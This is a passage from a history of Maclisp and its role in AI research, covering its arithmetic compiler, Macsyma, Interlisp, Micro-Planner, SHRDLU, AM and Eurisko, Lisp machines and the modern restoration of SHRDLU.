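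Programmers soon also used ERR and ERRSET to exit from deeply nested calls. A recursive search might find its answer twenty calls deep. Returning the answer through every call was awkward, so the program called ERR to jump straight back to the ERRSET around the search. But ERRSET also caught real errors. If a bug made the search fail, the program received NIL, as if there had been nothing to find.

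In June 1972 Maclisp gained CATCH and THROW. CATCH marks a place to return to, and THROW jumps there with a value, without trapping errors. Steele and Gabriel present them as the solution to the misuse of ERRSET. White, who devised them, instead mentions Gerald Sussman's AI language Conniver, which needed to abandon database searches that had gone down a wrong path. The two accounts are compatible, because people had been misusing ERRSET for jobs like abandoning a search.

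### Arithmetic

White recalled that in 1968 the accepted opinion was that Lisp was inherently a hundred times slower than FORTRAN at arithmetic. Lisp did have a disadvantage, because a Lisp variable can hold any kind of object and so stores a number as a pointer to somewhere else in memory. To add two numbers, Lisp had to check their types, follow the pointers, and allocate new storage for the result, which the garbage collector later had to recover.

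In 1969 William Martin, who worked on the algebra system Macsyma, reduced the storage for an ordinary number from three words to one. White, Golden and Eric Rosen then worked on a compiler that could use the machine's arithmetic instructions directly. Programmers could declare that a variable held only single-word integers or only floating-point numbers, or use operators that implied the type, such as + for integers and +$ for floating-point numbers.

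The compiler still had to pass numbers to functions that took pointers as arguments. Steele (1977), in *Fast Arithmetic in MacLisp*, explained the solution with the call (FOO (+ A 5)). The compiled code adds 5 to the number in A and puts the result on a stack reserved for integers. It gives FOO a pointer to that place on the stack and removes the number when FOO returns, so the garbage collector has nothing to recover.

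This is safe only if no pointer to the number survives the call. If FOO puts its argument in a list, the compiled code first copies the number into permanent storage. As a result, even after a function assigns the value of X to Q, EQ, which compares pointers, can report that they are different.

Richard Fateman of the Macsyma group published a test of the new compiler in 1973. Pratt describes what appears to be the same test, in which Lisp ran about 1.2 times as fast as DEC's FORTRAN on a PDP-10. The two compilers produced almost identical instructions for the arithmetic, but Lisp was faster because it called procedures more efficiently. Pratt admitted that the FORTRAN compiler was old. Steele and Gabriel report that the comparison prompted DEC to improve its compiler until it was hard for Lisp to compete.

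Stavros Macrakis, who had helped design Maclisp's storage system, later challenged the popular belief that Maclisp was as fast as FORTRAN. Macrakis (1985), in *Speed with numbers*, counted how many times compiled code used memory on each pass through two loops:

| Compiler | Multiplying two vectors | Adding up a two-dimensional array |
|---|---|---|
| DEC's newer FORTRAN, optimised | 6 | 6 |
| DEC's newer FORTRAN, not optimised | 7 | 9, plus a multiplication |
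| DEC's older FORTRAN, F40 | 8 | 10, plus a multiplication |
| Maclisp | 23 | 16, plus a multiplication |

He chose these loops to show FORTRAN's strength with arrays, but Lisp did better on procedure calls. By his formulas, a call with two arguments, neither used to return a result, took about 25 memory references in FORTRAN and 6 to 12 in Maclisp.

In the same online discussion, Hedrick (1985) guessed that Fateman had tested against F40, an old compiler. But F40 also beat Maclisp in both of these loops, so the compiler's age can't be the whole explanation. The choice of program mattered too, and Macrakis pointed out that Fateman had given only one example. That example refuted the idea that Lisp must be a hundred times slower, but it gave little evidence about programs that spend their time on arrays.

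### Macsyma

Macsyma, the program that motivated much of this work, manipulated algebraic formulas, as McCarthy's differentiation program had done on a small scale. It grew out of two Lisp 1.5 programs, Joel Moses's SIN and Martin's MATHLAB. Moses estimated that rewriting Macsyma in machine language would only double its speed and would take people away from mathematical research.

Algebra needs exact whole numbers, which soon become too large for a machine word. On the PDP-10, the largest integer that fit in one word was 2³⁵ − 1, about 34 billion, while 14! is over 87 billion. Moses and Martin therefore asked for integers of any length, called bignums, and Maclisp got them in 1970 or 1971. The system stored a bignum as a sign and a list of ordinary integers, so only memory limited its size. Most of the algorithms came from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*.

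Macsyma's size also forced improvements. In the early 1970s, loading all its compiled routines took about an hour because Lisp had to assemble them each time. Steele and White introduced a format that needed much less processing, which cut the time to two minutes. They later let users on the same computer share the parts of Macsyma that never changed.

The Macsyma group also paid for Maclisp from 1972 until the early 1980s, with money from the US Department of Energy and its predecessors. The AI Laboratory's vision researchers had been the language's main users until about 1973. AI researchers benefited from the results of Maclisp's development, but that development depended heavily on a computer algebra project.

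### Interlisp

Maclisp's main rival was Interlisp, which began as BBN Lisp at the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Much of its character came from Warren Teitelman, who believed that people's time was worth more than the computer's. Teitelman recounts in *History of Interlisp* that programmers could edit a function inside Lisp while the program was paused, then resume the program. From 1970 they could also undo earlier commands, even out of order.

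Its best-known feature was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a program used an unknown name, DWIM looked for a similar one and either corrected the mistake or asked the user. It could even repair 8COND, which people typed when they meant (COND but missed the shift key. Maclisp users joked that DWIM corrected only the mistakes Teitelman tended to make.

Maclisp programmers kept their programs in text files and edited them with separate tools. Interlisp programmers mostly changed the lists in memory, and the system wrote them out to files. Overwriting macro calls was therefore tolerable in Maclisp, because the file still held the original, but it would have damaged the main copy of an Interlisp program.

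The dialects also differed in how they handled calls with the wrong number of arguments. A Maclisp function with three arguments had to receive exactly three. Interlisp supplied NIL for missing arguments and ignored extra ones. This made optional arguments easy but could hide errors.

About a dozen people from the two groups met at MIT in 1974 to look for common ground, and found little. Interlisp adopted read tables, and Maclisp adopted Interlisp's rule that the car and cdr of NIL are NIL. This let programmers ask for the third element of a list without first checking that the list was long enough. White gives a more practical reason for the change, to help a group move an Interlisp program to Maclisp. The program answered questions about moon rocks.

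Steele and Gabriel suspect that a shortage of memory kept the groups apart. Interlisp's tools occupied the same memory as the user's program, and Macsyma's developers wanted that space for themselves.

### The address limit and Maclisp's descendants

An 18-bit pointer can address 2¹⁸ words (about 256K), or roughly one megabyte. When BBN bought its PDP-10 in 1969, this address space seemed so large that Teitelman and his colleagues seriously considered not writing a garbage collector. By 1977, White called its limited size Maclisp's major problem. After overhead, only about 180K words remained for data and compiled programs, and Macsyma was running out of room.

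The limit was hard to remove because Maclisp relied on fitting two pointers into each word. DEC later extended the PDP-10's addresses, but the longer pointers needed a word each, so programmers would have had to redesign nearly all of Lisp's data structures. Maclisp's large assembly-language core was also hard to move to another type of computer. Moon and others built a version for Multics, which had much more virtual memory. Macsyma ran on that version, but few people used it there. DEC eventually abandoned the PDP-10 for its newer VAX line.

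White, Steele and others designed NIL, the "New Implementation of Lisp", as Maclisp's successor on the VAX. They again wrote a large core in assembly language, and NIL never became widely used.

Scheme began as an experiment in Maclisp. In 1975 Sussman and Steele wanted to understand Carl Hewitt's theory of actors, in which a program consists of objects that send each other messages. They wrote a small Lisp interpreter with lexical scoping and added actors to it, then found that the finished code handled actors and functions identically. Lexically scoped functions could already do what actors did, so they built Scheme around such functions.

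By 1981 Maclisp had so many descendants that ARPA, the US defence agency that funded much of the research, called a meeting about the future of Lisp. Interlisp's supporters presented a united plan. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University described the Maclisp side as "four well-defined groups going in four well-defined directions". Richard Gabriel, White and Steele then began persuading these groups to cooperate, and Steele published the first definition of their shared language, Common Lisp, in 1984.

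Common Lisp included macros, bignums and many other features from Maclisp and its descendants. Its designers considered separating the empty list from the symbol NIL and the value "false". In 1982 the staff of Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines, argued that the benefit would be small compared with the work of converting existing programs. NIL kept all three meanings, and its car and cdr were still NIL.

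## Why AI researchers used Lisp, and why most stopped

James Slagle, the student whose function testr exposed the problem with dynamic scoping, was writing SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator). Integration is harder to program than differentiation. McCarthy's diff needed one rule for each form of expression, but students learn integration as a collection of methods that may not work. To integrate x·e^(x²), for example, a student has to notice that x is half the derivative of x². Substituting u for x² then leaves ½e^u, which is easy to integrate. SAINT tried many of the methods students use, and each attempt could produce new integrals to solve.

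Slagle described the program in his 1961 MIT thesis, which Minsky supervised, and in a journal article, *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus*. Running on an IBM 7090, it solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman calculus examinations in an average of two minutes each, about the level of a good student. Slagle concluded that recognising patterns, such as the link between x and x², was fundamental. He also wrote that more memory and easier ways to handle symbols would have helped greatly, so the Lisp of 1961 was far from ideal even for its intended work.

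### New languages inside Lisp

Other researchers made Lisp more convenient by building new languages in it. One of the first was Daniel Bobrow's METEOR, a version of COMIT. A COMIT program was a set of rules that the computer repeatedly compared with a row of symbols, replacing the parts that matched. METEOR worked the same way, but its rules were Lisp lists.

In the uncut draft of their history, Steele and Gabriel report that METEOR took slightly under 300 punched cards of Lisp, while COMIT's interpreter occupied about 10,000 words of memory on the same type of computer. They treat each word as roughly one line of assembly language, which would make METEOR over thirty times shorter. The comparison somewhat favors Lisp, because it leaves out Lisp's reader and garbage collector, which METEOR relied on. But METEOR's author didn't have to write them, which was the advantage of working inside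 Lisp.

METEOR could match only flat rows of symbols, but Adolfo Guzmán's CONVERT could also match lists within lists. Carl Hewitt's Planner, designed at MIT for proving theorems, was much more ambitious. A Lisp program calls a function by name, but a Planner program states a goal, and the system looks for any procedure whose pattern matches it. If a choice leads to failure, the system automatically backtracks, returning to the last point where it had an alternative and trying that instead.

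Nobody ever completed Planner as Hewitt had envisioned it. Gerald Sussman, Drew McDermott and Eugene Charniak implemented part of it as Micro-Planner, inside the PDP-6 Lisp that became Maclisp. A Micro-Planner program that looks for a red block supporting a pyramid consists of four goals:

```
(THGOAL (#IS $?X1 #BLOCK))
(THGOAL (#COLOR $?X1 #RED))
(THGOAL (#IS $?X2 #PYRAMID))
(THGOAL (#SUPPORT $?X1 $?X2))
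```

Here # marks a concept and $? marks a variable. For the first goal, the system chooses a block from a database of facts. If the block is blue, the second goal fails and the system goes back to choose another. Once it has a red block, it tries the pyramids one at a time. If the block supports none of them, the system returns to the first goal and takes the next block. The programmer doesn't need to write loops, because backtracking tries the alternatives automatically.

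### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd used Micro-Planner for SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about toy blocks on a table. It could move the blocks with a simulated robot arm and answer questions about what it had done. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, his MIT thesis, explained how it handled "Pick up the red ball":

1. The parser identifies a command with the verb "pick up" and the object "the red ball". The grammar is itself a program, so it can call other routines during parsing to check whether a phrase makes sense.
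2. The word "the" signals a particular object. The program turns the description into a search like the one above and finds the ball, which the database calls :B7.
3. The program combines this with the meaning of the verb and writes a piece of Micro-Planner code: (THGOAL (#PICKUP :B7) (THUSE TC-PICKUP)).
4. Micro-Planner runs the code. THUSE recommends a procedure, TC-PICKUP, which grasps an object and raises the hand.

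Given the phrase "a red ball", SHRDLU would pass the description to a procedure instead of the name of a particular ball. The procedure could then choose a red ball that was easy to reach.

Suppose that the hand is already holding a block, :B2. The program then has to set up a series of goals, each to help achieve the one before:

| Goal | What the program does |
|---|---|
| (#PICKUP :B7) | sets the goal of grasping the ball |
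| (#GRASP :B7) | checks that the robot can move the ball, then finds that the hand is full |
| (#GET-RID-OF :B2) | tries the table as a place for the block |
| (#PUTON :B2 :TABLE) | finds a large enough empty space |
| (#PUT :B2 (453 201 0)) | calculates where the hand must go |
| (#MOVEHAND (553 301 100)) | adds the movement to the plan |

The program then plans to release :B2 and checks that nothing is on top of :B7. If it had to remove something, it would need to grasp that object first, so the grasping procedure would call itself. Nothing moves on the screen until the program has built a complete plan from three basic actions (moving the hand, grasping and letting go). If the space chosen for :B2 causes trouble later, Micro-Planner backtracks and tries another.

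SHRDLU also recorded the larger goals behind its actions, so it could explain them. When a user asked why it had put a block on the table, the program could look up the goal above that action and answer that it had done so to get rid of the block. If the user kept asking why, it moved up the chain of goals until it answered "because you asked me to".

Winograd's program depended heavily on Lisp's treatment of programs as data. When a person typed "I like red blocks", SHRDLU wrote a new procedure that proved the person liked something by proving that it was a block and that it was red. Every word's definition was also a Lisp program. For most nouns, the program did little more than fill in a standard form, but the one for "one", as in "the green one", searched the earlier conversation for what the word replaced.

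In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd reported that SHRDLU used about 100K of storage on the PDP-10 and took 10 to 15 seconds on average to answer. He had limited it to a tiny world so that it could handle that world in depth. Even so, when asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example. When next told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. The answer was implicit in its procedures, but it could not examine them. Storing programs as lists made such examination possible, but someone still had to write the code to do it.

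### What was wrong with backtracking

Micro-Planner failed in some complicated cases, and its method for matching two patterns that both contained variables was incomplete. Sussman and McDermott also came to think that automatic backtracking was a bad idea. In 1972 they argued that it was just an overcomplicated way to write nested loops that try every possibility, and that it hid from the programmer how inefficient this search was.

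Reordering the four goals above shows the problem. Suppose the program chooses a block, then a pyramid, and only then checks whether the block is red. If the block is blue, the program goes back to its most recent choice, the pyramid, and tries another one. It tries every pyramid on the table before it replaces the block, even though the choice of pyramid doesn't affect the block's colour.

Sussman and McDermott designed Conniver to give programmers explicit control. A Conniver program could pause one line of reasoning, work on another, and come back. They wrote it in Lisp and stored the state of each paused computation as lists, so the garbage collector could reclaim any the program abandoned.

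Hewitt and his student Brian Smith considered this an advance, but objected that programmers now had to think about low-level details and that Conniver programs easily fell into endless loops. Hewitt's alternative was the theory of actors, which led Sussman and Steele to Scheme. Sussman and his students later returned to search with a method called dependency-directed backtracking. It records which choices a failure depended on, so in the example it could go straight back to the blue block.

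### How much did the language matter?

Lisp let researchers try out new language designs quickly. Steele and Gabriel estimate that a programmer could build an interpreter for a new dialect inside an existing Lisp in an hour or less. Programmers could also write part of a program, test it and change it without waiting long for it to compile, which suited problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

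A stronger claim is that Lisp contributed to what a program discovered. Douglas Lenat's AM, written at Stanford in the 1970s, looked for interesting mathematical concepts. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started with a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to explore. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and the fact that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

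In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed part of this success to the closeness of Lisp and mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp function often produced another meaningful mathematical function. For example, a recursive test for whether two lists are equal compares their cars and then their cdrs. If a program deletes the comparison of the cars, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

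Lenat's next program, Eurisko, tried to discover new heuristics in the same way. Each heuristic was at first a large piece of Lisp code, and small changes to it usually produced nonsense. Lenat got better results after breaking each heuristic into dozens of parts, with a vocabulary designed for the purpose. Lisp had helped AM because short Lisp functions happened to fit elementary mathematics, but it didn't help in this way with heuristics until Lenat built another language on top of it.

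Researchers also did well-known AI work in other languages. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by finding key words and rearranging the user's sentences. Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and got the program running again on an emulated IBM 7094 (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). The code is in MAD-SLIP, which gave the algebraic language MAD the list processing that ELIZA needed, much as FLPL had added list processing to FORTRAN.

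In Europe, many researchers used POP-2, which its designers also intended for AI. Julian Davies implemented a version of Planner in it at Edinburgh, so Lisp was not the only language in which one could build others. Prolog, Lisp's main rival, had a built-in search like Planner's and a complete method for matching patterns, called unification. Unifying (LIKES X PYRAMID) with (LIKES FRIEND Y) gives X the value FRIEND and Y the value PYRAMID. Sussman later told Steele that Prolog seemed to be the first correct implementation of Micro-Planner.

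These cases make it hard to explain Lisp's dominance by the language alone. McCarthy thought its core was a kind of local optimum, which small changes would make worse, and he stressed the value of representing programs as lists. Gabriel and Steele (2008), in *A Pattern of Language Evolution*, emphasise the circumstances of the people who chose a language. In their account, the language had to run well on the computers those people already owned, fit their habits, solve a pressing problem and have some prestige.

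Most major American AI laboratories had a PDP-10, where Lisp ran well. In 1978 Maclisp's programmers adapted it to five other PDP-10 operating systems so that laboratories elsewhere could run MIT's software. Users relied on a "wizard down the hall" for advice because the manuals were often out of date. White and Steele played this role at MIT, and Gabriel did at Stanford. Lisp also received direct funding. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* lists the implementation of Planner as a research area alongside vision and robotics.

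Gabriel and Steele had first included their theory in a 1992 draft of their history of Lisp for a conference on the history of programming languages. Michael Mahoney, the historian working with them, thought they hadn't substantiated it properly, and they took it out. The theory also works best as an explanation of why one Lisp dialect beat another. But the two kinds of explanation fit together. Lisp's design made it useful to the first AI groups, and once they had shared programs, suitable computers and local experts, a newcomer needed a strong reason to choose anything else.

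### Lisp machines

By the early 1970s the PDP-10, with its megabyte of memory, was becoming too small for this work. It ran about a million instructions per second, and its users had to share it. In 1974 Greenblatt started a project at the AI Laboratory to build a single-user computer designed to run Lisp. Moon, Richard Stallman and others later joined him.

The new machines had a larger address space and stored a type tag with each pointer or number, a few bits that recorded what kind of object it was. A PDP-10 needed extra instructions to check types unless the programmer declared them in advance. A Lisp machine's processor could check the tags while performing an operation. For (+ A B), it added the values directly if both tags indicated small integers. Otherwise, it switched to a routine for other kinds of numbers or reported an error. Programs could therefore be fast without declarations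 and still catch type errors.

Programmers at MIT had kept their tools separate from Maclisp to save space. With the extra memory, they wrote a complete working environment in Lisp, much as Interlisp's designers had done. According to *VLISP documents; LISP Bulletin #2 and #3*, work on Lisp machines was overtaking PDP-10 Maclisp by about June 1983, when Kent Pitman published the final Maclisp manual.

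Members of the laboratory founded two companies to sell the machines, Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics. Xerox and Texas Instruments sold their own. Many customers were building expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Demand for the machines fell sharply in the late 1980s. LMI went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics declined and went bankrupt in the 1990s.

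Cheaper general-purpose computers were one cause. Workstations improved quickly because manufacturers could sell them to engineers of every kind. Better compilers and garbage collectors let them run Lisp well, so researchers who still needed Lisp no longer needed specialized Lisp machines.

The expert-systems business weakened Lisp's position in AI because companies needed programs that ran efficiently on their existing computers and worked with their other software. One of the best-known expert systems was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon University developed for DEC to work out the configuration of VAX computers. It used a rule language called OPS5, which programmers first implemented in Lisp and later rewrote in BLISS, a lower-level language, for speed. Steele and Gabriel note that C also became a popular alternative for AI in the early 1980s. When the market for expert systems shrank, Lisp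 lost many of its remaining commercial users.

Neural networks took over most AI research only in the 2010s, too late to explain the fall of the Lisp machines, but they removed much of the original reason for using Lisp. A neural network stores what it has learned in large arrays of numbers, not in expressions that a program takes apart. Most researchers now write in Python, which passes the arithmetic to compiled libraries and graphics processors. Python also has the advantage Lisp once had of established tools and local experts. Good Lisp compilers can handle arrays too, but a researcher who chose Lisp would have to give up most of the field's shared software.

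### Lisp today and the return of SHRDLU

In April 2026, McJones observed in *LISP History Collection* that Lisp was still in use. Programmers extend the Emacs text editor in its own Lisp dialect, and Maxima, a descendant of Macsyma, runs in Common Lisp. Some businesses use Clojure, a newer dialect.

Enthusiasts have also revived the MIT systems. Brinkhoff (2020) announced in *ITS version 671 from 1971 found* the discovery of a nearly complete copy of the AI Laboratory's PDP-10 files from 1971, including the source code of Maclisp and Macsyma. In July 2024, Swenson (2024) reported in *SHRDLU and MicroPlanner* that both of those programs were running on an emulated PDP-10.

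Swenson worked from MIT source files of 1974 and explained the difficulties in an online discussion, *SHRDLU Source Code?* (2024). Maclisp had changed so much that the old code would not run in the surviving version. For example, the 1974 compiler treated free variables dynamically, while later compilers treated them lexically. Some faults remained in August 2024. The restored program could not interpret "to the right of", and the cause was hard to find because much of the code was inside calls to ERRSET, which hid the errors.

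The restoration also raised doubts about a famous demonstration of SHRDLU, which turned out to be a script that replays a conversation without running the program. Winograd told Swenson that SHRDLU had produced every response in it, but possibly over several sessions, with bugs fixed in between. The demonstration also predated a complete rewrite of the program in 1971 or 1972. The restored SHRDLU gives exactly the same answers to most of the script's questions and commands.
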